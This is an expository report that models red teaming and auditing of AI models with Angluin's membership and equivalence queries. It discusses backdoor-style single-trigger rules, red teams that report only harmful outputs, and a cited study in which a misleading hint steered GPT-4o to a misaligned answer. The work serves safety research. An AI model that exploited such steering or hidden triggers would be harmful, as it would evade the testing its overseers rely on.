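# Exact Learning with Membership and Equivalence Queries as a Model of Red Teaming and Probing AI Models

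## Query learning, and two ways to apply it to an AI model

Query learning is a branch of the mathematical theory of machine learning. It studies how a learner can identify an unknown rule by choosing which questions to ask about it, instead of waiting for examples. Dana Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) sets out the basic kinds of question and proves how many of them a learner needs for several kinds of rule.

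People who test AI models also choose their own questions. A developer runs a model on an input chosen to be difficult. A red team is a group that searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developer retrains or patches the model when the team finds one. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red teaming language models, adopts an industry body's definition of the practice as a "structured process for probing AI systems and products" in search of harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. Query learning gives a way to reason about how many probes and failure reports are enough for a given kind of behaviour, and when no feasible number is enough. The analogy needs care because an AI model can have two different roles in it.

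### Targets, hypotheses and queries

One example is an assistant that issues refunds for an online shop. The shop forbids a refund if the amount is high and the customer has no receipt, or if the account is new and the delivery address has changed. It permits all other refunds. Four yes/no facts describe each request, so there are 16 possible inputs, of which the shop forbids 7 and permits 9. This is a simplification, since real requests arrive as free text.

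The unknown rule is the target, written c, and c(x) is its correct answer on input x, here "forbidden" or "permitted". The hypothesis, written h, is the learner's current proposal for the target. (Angluin wrote of sets, such as the set of forbidden requests, which are equivalent to yes/no rules.) The hypothesis class is the set of rules from which the learner assumes the target comes, and this assumption greatly affects how much the learner has to find out. There are 65,536 yes/no rules on four facts, but only 168 remain if the learner knows in advance that each fact can only count against a refund. These include the rule that forbids everything and the rule that forbids nothing. The learner can then also infer the answers to some requests it has not asked about. For example, if the shop forbids a refund of a high amount without a receipt on an old account, it must forbid the same refund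 on a new one.

In a membership query, the learner picks an input x and receives c(x). For example, the learner might ask whether the assistant may refund a high amount without a receipt to an old account with an unchanged address, and receive the answer "no".

In an equivalence query, the learner submits a whole hypothesis and receives either confirmation that it is right or a counterexample, which is an input on which the hypothesis and the target differ. Suppose the learner proposes to forbid every high amount and nothing else. This hypothesis is wrong on 5 of the 16 requests, since it blocks 3 that the shop permits and allows 2 that the shop forbids. Any of these five could be returned as the counterexample. Angluin made no assumption about the choice and counted a method as successful only if it works whichever one the learner receives, so the guarantee holds even when the counterexamples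 come from somebody unhelpful or hostile.

Whatever answers the queries is the oracle: a person, a red team, a test suite or, in some cases, the AI model itself.

Angluin defined four other queries, each of which takes a whole hypothesis h. A subset query checks whether the shop forbids everything that h forbids and, if not, returns a request that h wrongly blocks. A superset query checks whether h forbids everything that the shop forbids and, if not, returns a request that h missed. A disjointness query checks whether h and the target have no forbidden request in common. An exhaustiveness query checks whether every possible request is forbidden by h, the target or both.

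The superset query matters more for red teaming than its place on this list suggests. A team that reports harmful outputs but never needless refusals is answering a superset query, whether or not its members realize it, so an assistant that refuses every refund would pass.

The goal is exact learning, which means that the learner must always stop and its final hypothesis must agree with the target on every input. Angluin contrasted this with PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a weaker goal from Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. In PAC learning, the examples come at random from a fixed distribution, and with high probability the learner must end with a hypothesis that errs on at most a small fraction of inputs from that distribution. An assistant that errs on one request in a million does very well by the PAC standard, but a fraudster who can choose what to type will look for that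 one request.

A learner is efficient if its running time and number of queries grow at most polynomially with the size of the target and of the inputs. With four facts, 16 membership queries are enough to identify the target, so efficiency hardly matters. With forty facts, the same approach takes over a trillion. A learner is proper if it may submit only hypotheses from the hypothesis class. Angluin imposed this restriction nearly throughout, and warned that her lower bounds (proofs that no method can succeed with fewer queries) depend strongly on it.

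### Learning the specification and learning the model

An AI model can be the hypothesis, or it can be the target.

A developer who wants the model to behave acceptably is learning the specification. The target is acceptable behaviour, the hypothesis is the current model, and each round of training or patching produces a new hypothesis. An auditor who wants to know what a finished model does is learning the model itself. The target is the model's actual behaviour, and the hypothesis is the auditor's description of it.

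| | Learning the specification | Learning the model |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | The developer, with the training process | The auditor |
| Target (c) | Acceptable behaviour: which refunds the shop forbids | Actual behaviour: which refunds the assistant refuses |
| Hypothesis (h) | The current model | The auditor's description of the model |
| Membership query | Pick an input and ask a judge what the right output is | Pick an input and run the model on it |
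| Equivalence query | Hand over the model and ask for a failure | Hand over the description and ask for an input on which it mispredicts the model |
| Counterexample | An input on which the model behaves unacceptably | An input on which the model departs from the description |
| Who answers | A judge for single inputs; a red team, a test suite or users for the whole model | The model for single inputs; a test suite or a second team for the whole description |

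The columns are kept apart because the same act counts differently in each. Suppose training has left the assistant with only half of the shop's rule, so it refuses requests for high amounts without a receipt and pays all others. A tester asks for a small refund, with a receipt, from a new account with a changed address, and the assistant pays it.

For the auditor, this is a complete membership query. The target is the assistant's behavior and the answer is "pays", so the auditor doesn't need to know whether paying was right.

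For the developer, the run has produced only h(x), the output of a hypothesis the developer can already run at will, and this gives no information about c(x). The probe becomes a membership query only once a judge, the person or system that decides whether an output is acceptable, labels the result, in this case by ruling that the shop forbids the refund. The labelled probe is then also a counterexample, since h(x) and c(x) differ. So a developer with a judge can sometimes do a red team's work. But a thousand labelled probes without an error are not equivalent to a "yes" from an equivalence query, because the next input may fail.

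Mixing up the columns makes it easy to underestimate the work that queries take. Running a model a million times takes computing time. Getting a million verdicts takes the time of judges, who also make mistakes, and some inputs may have no sensible verdict. Angluin had already raised this concern, noting that a system learning to classify X-rays of possible tumours might have trouble generating X-rays for an expert to look at. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case from 1992, in which Baum and Lang found that the handwritten characters their learning algorithm generated as queries often looked meaningless to the people who had to label them. Prompts that attackers assemble by automatic search can also look like gibberish, and it isn't obvious what an acceptable reply to them would be. The auditor doesn't have this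 problem, because the model returns some output for any input.

A patch to the assistant also means something different in each column. For the developer, the patched assistant is the next hypothesis, and the target stays the same as long as the shop keeps its policy. For the auditor, the patch replaces the target, so answers collected before it may no longer hold.

Success in one column also doesn't guarantee success in the other. An auditor who concludes "refuses high amounts without a receipt, pays everything else" has learned the model exactly, but the assistant is still paying refunds that the shop forbids. Somebody could find the missing half by comparing that description with the shop's policy, but this requires a written policy or a judge who can assess a whole description, and the audit provides neither.

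### Earlier versions of the comparison

The idea of treating software as the hypothesis and its user's intentions as the target predates language models. Angluin described a debugging system that Ehud Shapiro built in the early 1980s for Prolog programs. The user has the correct behaviour in mind, and Shapiro assumed that if the program does not match it, somebody will eventually come across an input that shows the error. Angluin remarked that this is in essence an equivalence query. The debugger then asks the user membership queries, such as whether 3 is a member of the list [1, 2], until it has traced the error to a particular statement. The system has all the main parts of learning the specification, but the repair step does not carry over to a neural network, which has no list of readable statements to search for the false one.

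Christiano's essay *Learning with catastrophes* (2016, later republished on the Alignment Forum) describes nearly the same structure for AI safety. It assumes an oracle that can judge whether any transcript of what an agent saw and did is catastrophic, including transcripts that never occurred. Before each episode, the training process searches all possible environments for one in which the agent produces a catastrophic transcript. When it finds one, it adds the transcript to the training data with a penalty and searches again. Christiano argued that this loop must end because a competent learner needs only a limited number of corrections to learn a policy that avoids catastrophe. In Angluin's terms, which Christiano did not use, the oracle is the judge and the search is a one-sided equivalence query, since it finds only catastrophes.

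Christiano identified the search's exponential running time as the main obstacle. He proposed replacing the search with a second AI system trained to find failures, but did not think this could work on its own. The argument also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. This corresponds to Angluin's assumption that the target lies in the hypothesis class. A commenter called Christiano's assumption somewhat strong because, if the oracle evaluates only outcomes, an environment that can do anything computable can produce a catastrophic one regardless of what the agent does. A later forum post, *Online Learning 2*, described its treatment of catastrophes as a form of red teaming and cited Christiano's.

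*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct link between Angluin's queries and present-day AI models. Developers often revise a language model after users flag particular responses, and the paper models each release as an equivalence query and each flag as a counterexample. Users must accept a hypothesis that is exactly right, but unlike in exact learning, they may also accept one that is only good enough. A period without flags after a release therefore does not show that the model is correct. The paper keeps the learner proper, partly because developers usually update the parameters of a fixed architecture and so stay within one class.

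Braverman and colleagues also study what they call bandit feedback, in which a user marks a response as wrong without supplying a better one. When only two answers are possible, the flag is as informative as a correction, because if the assistant paid and the flag is right, it should have refused. With free text, a flag rules out only one response among very many. They prove bounds on the number of releases in both cases, for counterexamples that are not chosen in the most hostile way.

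Gourdeau and colleagues started from adversarial training, in which inputs that a model got wrong are added to its training data, and studied local versions of Angluin's two queries. With a local membership query, which Awasthi and colleagues introduced in 2013, the learner can ask for labels only near examples it already has. With a local equivalence query, which Gourdeau and colleagues introduced, the learner finds out whether h and c agree everywhere within some distance of a given example. If inputs are made of yes/no facts and the distance covers every input, the local equivalence query is the same as Angluin's equivalence query.

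They also separated two definitions of failure that are easy to confuse. Under the first, h fails at an input z near the original example x if h(z) differs from c(z), so somebody has to know the right answer at z. Under the second, h fails if h(z) differs from c(x), the right answer at x. The second definition doesn't need a judge's verdict at z, because it assumes that small changes never alter the right answer. That assumption is false for the refund rule, where changing a single fact, from "receipt" to "no receipt", can turn a permitted refund into a forbidden one.

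Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, also treat alignment as learning a hidden target, and count the mistakes a model makes while learning it. They measure this with the Littlestone dimension, which is the depth of the deepest tree of inputs on which every pattern of answers comes from some rule in the class. It equals the lowest worst-case number of mistakes any learner can achieve. But their inputs are individual tokens (the fragments of text a language model produces), and their target is the safest response to one restricted request, which is much narrower than a rule for how a model should treat all requests.

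On the side of learning the model, the nearest relatives are audits for fairness. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) lists Angluin's paper among its references. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes an auditor who keeps a set of candidate models consistent with the answers so far and picks the next input to narrow the remaining uncertainty. This is recognisably query learning, with a more modest aim: the auditor wants upper and lower bounds on one fairness measure and can stop well short of an exact description. (Its notation is a small trap. It writes h* for the model under audit, which in the terms used here is the target.)

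No published work appears to make the full comparison, which treats judged probes as membership queries and red-team reports as counterexamples, and keeps the two applications separate. The pieces above come from the literature, but the table, the refund rule and the reading of a harm-only red team as a superset oracle are this report's own and rest on the arguments given for them.

Whether a developer's red teaming or an auditor's probing will ever finish depends first on which hypothesis classes a learner can identify efficiently with these queries, which must be proved separately from the mapping. Rules shaped like the refund rule are easy to identify when both types of query are available. Other classes are hard even when the model's owner cooperates. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of queries an auditor needs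 that holds even when the owner is honest and hides nothing.

It depends just as much on whether the behaviour at issue lies in one of the learnable classes. For learning the specification, that depends on what people want from the model, and for learning the model, it depends on what training produces, so the answers could differ. Some formal work assumes a convenient answer. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical model of attack and repair, has a result in which finding one attack leads to a patch that covers a whole family of similar ones. The assistant that learned only the receipt half of the shop's rule wrongly pays 3 of the 16 possible requests. If the shop's developer responds to one fraudulent refund by forbidding all refunds to new accounts with changed addresses, that patch fixes all three errors, whereas a patch that blocks only the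 reported request fixes one. Only experiments and the records of red teams can show which of these happens in a trained network.

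## Proofs about learning from failure reports alone

Suppose the shop's developer never chooses inputs to ask a judge about. The developer releases the assistant, waits for somebody to report a failure, patches the assistant and releases it again. This is learning from equivalence queries alone. The number of releases depends on the class of rules the shop's policy comes from, but it can depend far more on which hypotheses the developer may submit and on who picks the failures to report.

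### One special input among 2^n

The simplest hard case is a class of rules that each single out one input. If n yes/no facts describe a request, there are 2^n possible requests. The shop forbids exactly one of them, the trigger, and the developer knows all of this except which request is the trigger. A model with a backdoor, which behaves normally except on one secret input, has the same structure. A proper learner must submit hypotheses of the form "forbid x and nothing else".

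Angluin proved in 1988 that such a learner may need 2^n − 1 queries. The proof uses an adversary who answers the queries without having settled on a trigger. The adversary keeps a list of inputs that could still be the trigger, starting with every input. If the learner submits "forbid x and nothing else", the adversary rejects this and gives x as the counterexample, since the shop permits x. If the learner asks a membership query about x, the adversary answers "permitted". Either way, the adversary crosses x off the list. Every answer so far would be true whichever remaining input was the trigger. Each query removes at most one input, and the learner cannot be certain until only one is left.

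With 20 facts, that makes 1,048,575 queries. A developer who released one patched model a day would need about 2,870 years. Adding membership queries doesn't lower the number, because probing one input also eliminates only that input. Angluin's adversary can handle subset and disjointness queries the same way.

The difficulty comes from requiring exactness. Angluin showed that PAC learning this class takes a number of random examples that grows only linearly with n. If the trigger is common, it turns up in the sample, and if it is rare, missing it barely raises the error rate. But a low error rate doesn't help against someone who is looking for the trigger.

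### Majority vote, and who does the searching

The lower bound also depends on the learner being proper. Angluin described a much faster strategy for learners without that restriction. The learner keeps a list of all rules consistent with the counterexamples so far and submits their majority vote, which forbids an input if more than half of the remaining rules forbid it. Any counterexample is an input on which the majority was wrong, so it eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. For a class of N rules, the learner therefore needs at most log2 N counterexamples, rounded down.

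For the refund shop, seven counterexamples are enough to find the right rule among the 168 in which each of the four facts can only count against a refund. The learner also stays proper, because if most of these rules forbid a request, the same rules forbid any request with those facts and more against it. Without the assumption about the facts, there are 65,536 rules and the bound is 16 counterexamples, which is no better than asking about each of the 16 requests.

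In the single-trigger class, each input is special in only one of the 2^n rules, so the majority vote is "no exceptions". This hypothesis is wrong only on the trigger, so the first counterexample must be the trigger, and a single failure report identifies the rule.

However, the trigger is as hard to find as before. The oracle does the search, and the query count does not include that effort. A red team that can only try requests one at a time may have to try all 1,048,576 of them. The other small query counts below also assume that someone finds a failure whenever one exists.

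Majority vote is also hard to compute, since a learner cannot list every remaining rule in a large class. Angluin found a class in which the learner can compute the vote without a list. Suppose the shop permits a refund only if the request passes every check in a set, and each check mentions at most k facts. Logicians call such a rule a k-CNF formula. The refund rule has two checks: "the amount is low or there is a receipt", and "the account is old or the address is unchanged". The learner starts with every possible check that mentions at most k facts. No request can pass them all, so the first assistant refuses everything. Each counterexample is a request that the shop permits and the assistant refuses, and the learner drops every check that this request fails. A permitted request passes all of the shop's own checks, so the learner never drops them.

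The number of reports is at most (2n + 1)^k. With forty facts and checks on at most two of them, the bound is 6,561 reports, compared with over a trillion possible requests. So if k is small, a developer can learn rules of this kind exactly without any probes.

The developer also has to see the failing inputs. Angluin considered restricted equivalence queries, in which the learner finds out that the hypothesis is wrong but receives no counterexample. Someone who runs a confidential test set and reveals only that the model failed is answering such a query. The learner may then need 2^n − 1 queries, even when k = 1 and membership queries are also allowed.

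### Littlestone dimension and mistake counts

The number of rules in a class is a rough guide to how many counterexamples a learner needs, as the single-trigger class showed. The Littlestone dimension is a more accurate guide. It is the depth of the deepest tree of inputs for which every pattern of answers fits some rule in the class.

For a small example, suppose that refunds come in seven sizes, 1 to 7, and the shop forbids every size from some threshold upwards. The threshold can be anything from 1 to 8, where 8 means that the shop forbids none. This gives eight rules on seven inputs. A tree for this class starts with size 4 and picks the next input according to the answer:

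| First input | Second input | Third input | Only threshold that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: forbidden | 2: forbidden | 1: forbidden | 1 |
| 4: forbidden | 2: forbidden | 1: permitted | 2 |
| 4: forbidden | 2: permitted | 3: forbidden | 3 |
| 4: forbidden | 2: permitted | 3: permitted | 4 |
| 4: permitted | 6: forbidden | 5: forbidden | 5 |
| 4: permitted | 6: forbidden | 5: permitted | 6 |
| 4: permitted | 6: permitted | 7: forbidden | 7 |
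| 4: permitted | 6: permitted | 7: permitted | 8 |

Every path has a rule that fits it, so the dimension is at least 3. A tree of depth 4 would have 16 paths and need 16 different rules, so the dimension is exactly 3. In general, the dimension is at most log2 N.

The single-trigger class has dimension 1, however large n is. Once the answer at one input is "forbidden", the learner has found the trigger and knows the answer at every other input. A tree of depth 2 would need a second input where both answers were still possible after that, so no such tree exists.

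*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies learners that respond to examples one at a time and are judged by their number of mistakes. The best strategy is to divide the remaining rules by the answer they give on each new input, and predict the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If the remaining rules have dimension d, the two groups cannot both have dimension d, because placing the input above their two trees would make a tree of depth d + 1. A mistake eliminates the group whose answer was predicted, so it lowers the dimension by at least one, and a learner that starts with dimension d makes at most d mistakes. No learner can guarantee fewer, since an adversary can present the inputs along a path down the deepest tree and declare each prediction wrong.

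Angluin credited Littlestone with methods for converting such predictors into equivalence-query learners and back. An equivalence-query learner can freeze a predictor, work out its answer on every input, and submit those answers as the hypothesis. A counterexample is an input on which the predictor errs, so the number of counterexamples cannot exceed the number of mistakes. In the other direction, a predictor can use an equivalence-query learner's current hypothesis until it errs, then give the learner that error as a counterexample. For the eight thresholds, the developer therefore needs at most three failure reports, plus a final release in which nobody can find a failure.

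The frozen predictor may not belong to the hypothesis class. For the single-trigger class, it is again the "no exceptions" hypothesis, which is outside the class and therefore unavailable to a proper learner. A dimension of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a proper learner needs few equivalence queries when the oracle is hostile.

### Counterexamples that are not hostile

Braverman and colleagues keep the learner proper and restrict the oracle instead. They call an oracle symmetric if, given the same earlier hypotheses, swapping the current hypothesis and the target would not change the probability that it returns any given input. Its choice of counterexample may depend on where the hypothesis and target disagree, but not on which is right. One such oracle draws at random from a fixed distribution, limited to inputs on which the two disagree. Another checks inputs in a fixed order, such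 as simplest first, and returns the first disagreement.

Choosing counterexamples at random makes a very large difference in the single-trigger class. If the learner submits "forbid x" and the trigger is t, the two rules disagree only on x and t. An oracle that picks one of these with equal probability reveals the trigger half the time. The learner therefore needs about three releases on average, including the correct one, whether there are 20 facts or 200.

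The general theorem is that, for any finite class of Littlestone dimension d and any symmetric oracle, some randomised proper learner needs at most 2d + 1 queries on average. For some symmetric oracle, every learner needs at least d/2 queries on average, so the upper bound is tight up to a constant factor.

In the proof of the upper bound, each release is a game. The learner picks a hypothesis h from the remaining rules, the opponent picks a target c from the same rules, and the opponent's score is the probability that the counterexample leaves the dimension unchanged. For any input on which h and c disagree, the rules that agree with h and the rules that agree with c cannot both keep the full dimension, for the reason given above. Since the oracle is symmetric, the opponent's scores for (h, c) and (c, h) add up to at most 1. If the learner knew the probabilities with which the opponent picks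 targets, copying them would keep the average score to at most one half. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the learner therefore has a single set of probabilities that achieves this bound against every target. Each failure report then lowers the dimension with probability at least one half, so each drop takes at most two reports on average. The final correct release adds one to the total.

The same bound holds if the target changes between releases, as long as each new target agrees with all the counterexamples so far. For example, a shop could work out its policy as it went along, provided it never reversed a ruling.

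When reports reveal only that an output was wrong, and there are k possible outputs, the bound rises to the order of d · k · log k. Braverman and colleagues show that this can be necessary, using a class in which identifying the target takes about d log k bits and each report supplies only about 1/k of a bit. Other classes may be easier, and they leave the exact bound for each class as an open problem. For an assistant with 1,000 stock replies, the extra factor is several thousand, ignoring constants. For free text, k is so large that the bound has no practical use unless the developer can sort replies into a few kinds, such as "pays" and "refuses".

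There may also be no fixed bound on the expected number of queries when the class is infinite. One example is the single-trigger class on the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with random counterexamples in which each number is half as likely as the one before. Its dimension is still 1, but if the trigger is a very large number, the counterexample is almost always the learner's own wrong guess, so no fixed bound holds. With finitely many numbers, the learner can avoid this by guessing the least likely remaining number, which makes the trigger always the more likely of the two counterexamples, but this infinite class has no least likely number.

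The learner must also know the probabilities with which the oracle picks counterexamples, since these set the scores in the game. A developer rarely knows these probabilities for a red team or the public. Braverman and colleagues suggest using samples from the relevant distribution instead, but leave this for future work.

### Whether red teams are symmetric

A fixed test suite that stops at the first wrong answer is symmetric, as long as it checks for both kinds of error. Most other sources of failure reports probably aren't. A team that adapts its prompts to the current model's weaknesses chooses them based on h specifically, so swapping h and c would change what it finds. A team that reports the most harmful failure first isn't symmetric either, because the swap turns a fraudulent payout into a needless refusal. Customers, by contrast, are likely to report needless refusals more often,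 because someone who wrongly receives a refund has no reason to complain.

The clearest case is a team that reports only harmful compliance, so an assistant that refuses everything passes. Such a team answers a superset query about whether the refused requests include all the forbidden ones or, equivalently, a subset query about whether the granted requests are all permitted.

How much one-sided reporting hinders the developer depends on the class. The analysis below applies Angluin's definitions and proofs to such reporting and does not come from the literature on red teaming.

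When the shop forbids exactly one request, harm-only reports are ideal. If the learner submits "forbid x" and x is not the trigger, the only harmful error is on the trigger, so the team must report the trigger. Every counterexample in Angluin's adversary argument was a needless refusal, which this team would never send.

The opposite happens if the shop permits exactly one request and forbids the rest. A proper learner submits "permit x and nothing else", and the only harmful error is x. Each report of x rules out just one candidate, so the learner may need 2^n − 1 reports. This class also has Littlestone dimension 1, so a learner with a symmetric oracle would need only three releases on average. The bound of Braverman and colleagues therefore doesn't hold when the team reports only harmful errors. If the learner may also submit "refuse everything", the team accepts it immediately and the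 learner never finds out which request the shop permits.

The refund rule falls between these cases. It can be learned exactly from harm reports alone, but not by the method that starts with an assistant that refuses everything. That method uses only reports of needless refusals, which the learner would never receive. The shop forbids a refund exactly when a request meets four conditions: the amount is high or the account is new; the amount is high or the address has changed; there is no receipt or the account is new; there is no receipt or the address has changed. The learner can start with every possible condition on at most two facts. No request meets them all, so the first assistant pays every refund. After each harmful payout, the learner drops the conditions that the request did not meet. The assistant never refuses a request that the shop permits, so its only errors are harmful payouts.

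The bound for the mirror-image method grows quickly as the shop's reasons for refusing multiply. With ten separate reasons of two facts each, every condition must mention ten facts, and for forty facts the bound exceeds the number of possible requests. Starting from refusal, the checks still mention only two facts each, and the bound stays at 6,561. These are upper bounds for two particular methods, so they don't prove that learning from harm-only reports must be this hard. They do suggest that complaints about needless refusals are worth collecting for safety as well as convenience, because these complaints can make the forbidden region much easier to learn.

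### Classes that failure reports cannot identify efficiently

The single-trigger class is artificial, and allowing one extra hypothesis makes it easy to learn. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) proved that some much more natural classes, including finite automata, have a similar difficulty that is harder to remove. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of internal states that reads an input one symbol at a time, changes state after each symbol, and accepts or rejects the input depending on its final state. Finite automata can often express rules about the order of events in a conversation, such as "pay no refund once the customer has disputed the charge, unless the customer has since withdrawn the dispute".

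The proof relies on what Angluin called approximate fingerprints. She constructed a collection of possible targets such that, for every hypothesis of polynomial size, there is an input on which the fraction of targets that agree with the hypothesis is smaller than 1/q(n), where q can be any polynomial. An adversary returns that input as the counterexample, which rules out only the few targets that agreed with the hypothesis there. After q(n)/2 queries, more than half of the collection is still possible. Therefore, no learner that submits automata of polynomial size can finish within a polynomial number of equivalence queries.

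Majority vote would still work if the learner could submit it. The vote was the simplest possible rule in the single-trigger class, but no polynomial-size automaton represents it for these collections.

The same paper covers context-free grammars and DNF formulas. A DNF formula corresponds to a policy that forbids a request if any one of a list of reasons applies, with no limit on the number of facts in a reason. Angluin's proof for this class shows that every such formula of moderate size either forbids some input with very few true facts or permits some input with very few false facts. The targets in her collection have reasons that each require several facts to be true. Nearly all of these targets permit the first kind of input and forbid the second, so in either case nearly all of them disagree with the hypothesis on that input. The result does not apply to the refund rule because each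 of its reasons mentions only two facts.

The proof does not rely on any unproven assumption about computational complexity, which is unusual for results of this type. However, it does depend on the form of the hypotheses. A developer submits neural networks rather than automata or lists of reasons, so the theorem does not directly rule out learning these behaviours from failure reports. Angluin also noted that the theorem does not rule out PAC learning. Her algorithm L* learns finite automata efficiently when the learner can also ask membership queries.

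Gavaldà (1994), in *On the Power of Equivalence Queries*, proved the converse, that every class without approximate fingerprints has a learning strategy that uses only polynomially many equivalence queries. So a polynomial number of failure reports is enough to learn a class exactly when the class has no approximate fingerprints. The strategy may still take far too long to compute.

### Failure reports compared with random data

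A developer who can accept a small error rate can learn more from failure reports than from the same number of random examples. Głuch and Urbanke proved this in *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness* (2021). In their model, counterexamples are drawn from the ordinary distribution of inputs, limited to those on which the current hypothesis is wrong. Let d be the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class produces every pattern of answers. To reach an error rate of ε, a learner needs on the order of d/ε random examples in the worst case, whereas a number of counterexamples proportional to d times a power of log(1/ε) is enough.

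The idea is to train a second model on the failures of the first. If the second model is right on half of those failures, using it only where the first is wrong would halve the error rate, and about log(1/ε) repetitions would bring the rate down to ε. This requires knowing where the first model is wrong, and a developer who knew that could simply reverse its answers there. Głuch and Urbanke avoid this requirement by having many models vote. They limit how confident the vote can become on any input, so that later models can still overturn an early mistake. The result is an improper hypothesis with a small error rate, not an exact one.

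The exponential advantage appears only at extremely small error rates, because the theorem raises the logarithm to the ninth power. For an error rate of one in a thousand, log(1/ε)^9 is about a billion, while 1/ε is only a thousand. Ignoring constants, the bound for counterexamples is smaller only when the error rate is below roughly one in two quadrillion. A better algorithm or proof might lower that power, but we can conclude little from the current theorem about the error rates that developers can measure. The count also leaves out the work of finding the failures, which become rarer as the model improves.

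### Predicting how many failures remain

Spelda and Stritecky argue that developers cannot, in general, compute the Littlestone dimension d of the relevant class and use it as the number of failures to plan for. They rely on a 2017 proof by Manurangsi and Rubinstein that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension to within a constant factor, even given the complete table of rules and inputs. From this, they conclude that nobody can predict how many mistakes a model will make relative to its safe responses. They see this as partly good news because attackers face the same obstacle as developers, a situation they call "safety symmetry" (unrelated to the symmetric oracles above).

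The mathematical result is solid, but it supports less than this. It assumes a form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used but unproven conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems. It also concerns the worst case, so it shows that some classes are hard to analyse, but not that the safe responses of an actual language model form one of them. The result rules out a reliably tight estimate, but a rough budget is easy to compute because the dimension is at most log2 N.

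A learner doesn't need to know the dimension, either. Spelda and Stritecky mention online learning methods that never compute it and instead ask an oracle for a rule consistent with the data so far. They set these methods aside because such an oracle would be hard to build in practice.

The protection against attackers looks weaker still. An attacker needs only one harmful output and doesn't need to estimate the total number of mistakes. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible, and claim only that an attacker cannot predictably steer the model towards contradicting a safe response the attacker doesn't know.

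Spelda and Stritecky's own demonstrations show why that last condition matters. They asked GPT-4o what follows from the difficulty of computing the Littlestone dimension, and treated one sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper as the safe answer. When they attached the paper to the request, they correctly predicted that the reply would begin with that sentence, as it also did with Gemini 2.0 Flash and two reasoning models. When they instead gave GPT-4o a hint that reversed the sentence, the model produced an answer they counted as misaligned. They ran only a handful of trials, all on one harmless question. The trials also suggest a problem with publishing the preferences behind a model's safe responses, as advocates of democratic oversight recommend, because attackers can read them too. Spelda and Stritecky propose publishing the preferences but training on a separate, private set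 of responses derived from them.

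## Proofs of efficient learning when probes are added

A failure report identifies an input that the assistant gets wrong, but not the reason it is wrong. Suppose a red team reports that the refund assistant wrongly paid a large refund to a new account without a receipt. The shop might forbid this refund because of the amount, the new account, the missing receipt, or some combination of them. A developer with only failure reports must wait for more of them to find out which, but one who can also ask membership queries can change one fact at a time and ask a judge about each variant.

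### Reducing a report to its cause

Angluin showed in 1988 how to learn monotone DNF formulas efficiently when probes are added. These are lists of reasons like the DNF formulas described earlier, except that no reason may require a fact to be false, so adding facts to a forbidden request never makes it permitted.

The refund rule has this form. Let a stand for a high amount, b for no receipt, c for a new account and d for a changed address. The shop forbids a refund if ab or cd applies. A string of four binary digits describes a request. For example, 1110 is a request for a high amount, with no receipt, from a new account whose address is unchanged.

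The learner starts with an empty list of reasons, which forbids nothing, and submits it. When a counterexample comes back, the learner treats all of the counterexample's true facts as a candidate reason. It removes each fact in turn and asks whether the shop forbids the request that has only the remaining facts. If so, the removed fact was unnecessary and the learner drops it for good. Otherwise, the learner puts the fact back. After trying every fact, the learner adds what is left to its list and submits the list again.

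If the first report is 1110 and the second is 0111, the probes go as follows:

| Report | Fact removed | Probe | Verdict | Facts left in the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | a | 0110 | permitted | abc |
| 1110 | b | 1010 | permitted | abc |
| 1110 | c | 1100 | forbidden | ab |
| 0111 | b | 0011 | forbidden | cd |
| 0111 | c | 0001 | permitted | cd |
| 0111 | d | 0010 | permitted | cd |

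The oracle accepts the third hypothesis, "forbid ab or cd". The learner has used three equivalence queries and six membership queries. The first three probes widened the patch from one request to four, because the reason ab covers every request with a high amount and no receipt.

For each report, the learner needs to try removing each fact only once, because if removing a fact makes a request permitted, removing it after other facts are gone also makes the request permitted. With n facts, each report therefore needs at most n probes (membership queries). Each report also produces a new reason, because the reported request met none of the reasons already on the list. If the rule has m reasons, none of them redundant, learning it takes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn probes. For 30 facts and 10 reasons, that is at most 11 equivalence queries and 300 probes, compared with 1,073,741,824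 possible requests.

The method also works with a red team that reports only harmful compliance, because every reason on the learner's list is genuine and so all the assistant's errors are harmful payouts. For the policy with ten reasons of two facts each, drawn from forty facts, 11 equivalence queries and at most 400 verdicts are enough when the learner can use probes. The method described earlier, which used harm reports alone, had a bound larger than the number of possible requests.

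A developer usually starts with some reasons for refusal already on the list. If the assistant already refuses high amounts without a receipt, the learner can start with ab on its list, and only the second half of the trace remains, which is one report, three probes and an acceptance. Starting from an existing rule works this simply only if all its reasons are genuine, because Angluin's algorithm has no step for removing a faulty reason that makes the assistant wrongly refuse requests. *Theory Revision with Queries* (Goldsmith, Szörényi and colleagues, 2003) studies how to correct a roughly correct rule with both types of query.

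The judge must also be able to rule on requests that no customer sent. In the trace, four of the six probes differ from the reported request by a single fact, which should make them fairly natural to assess. *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015) studies learners whose membership queries are limited to this distance. It proves that such queries help with certain DNF problems, and that without them the same problems are at least as hard as learning decision trees from random examples, which researchers widely believe is infeasible.

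### Why the reports are still necessary

Probes alone cannot replace the red team for monotone DNF. Angluin proved this with a class of rules that have many ordinary reasons to forbid a request and one hidden reason. Suppose forty facts form twenty pairs, and the shop forbids any request in which both facts of some pair are true. The hidden reason consists of one fact from each pair. The only request that triggers it without also triggering an ordinary reason is the one in which exactly those twenty facts are true.

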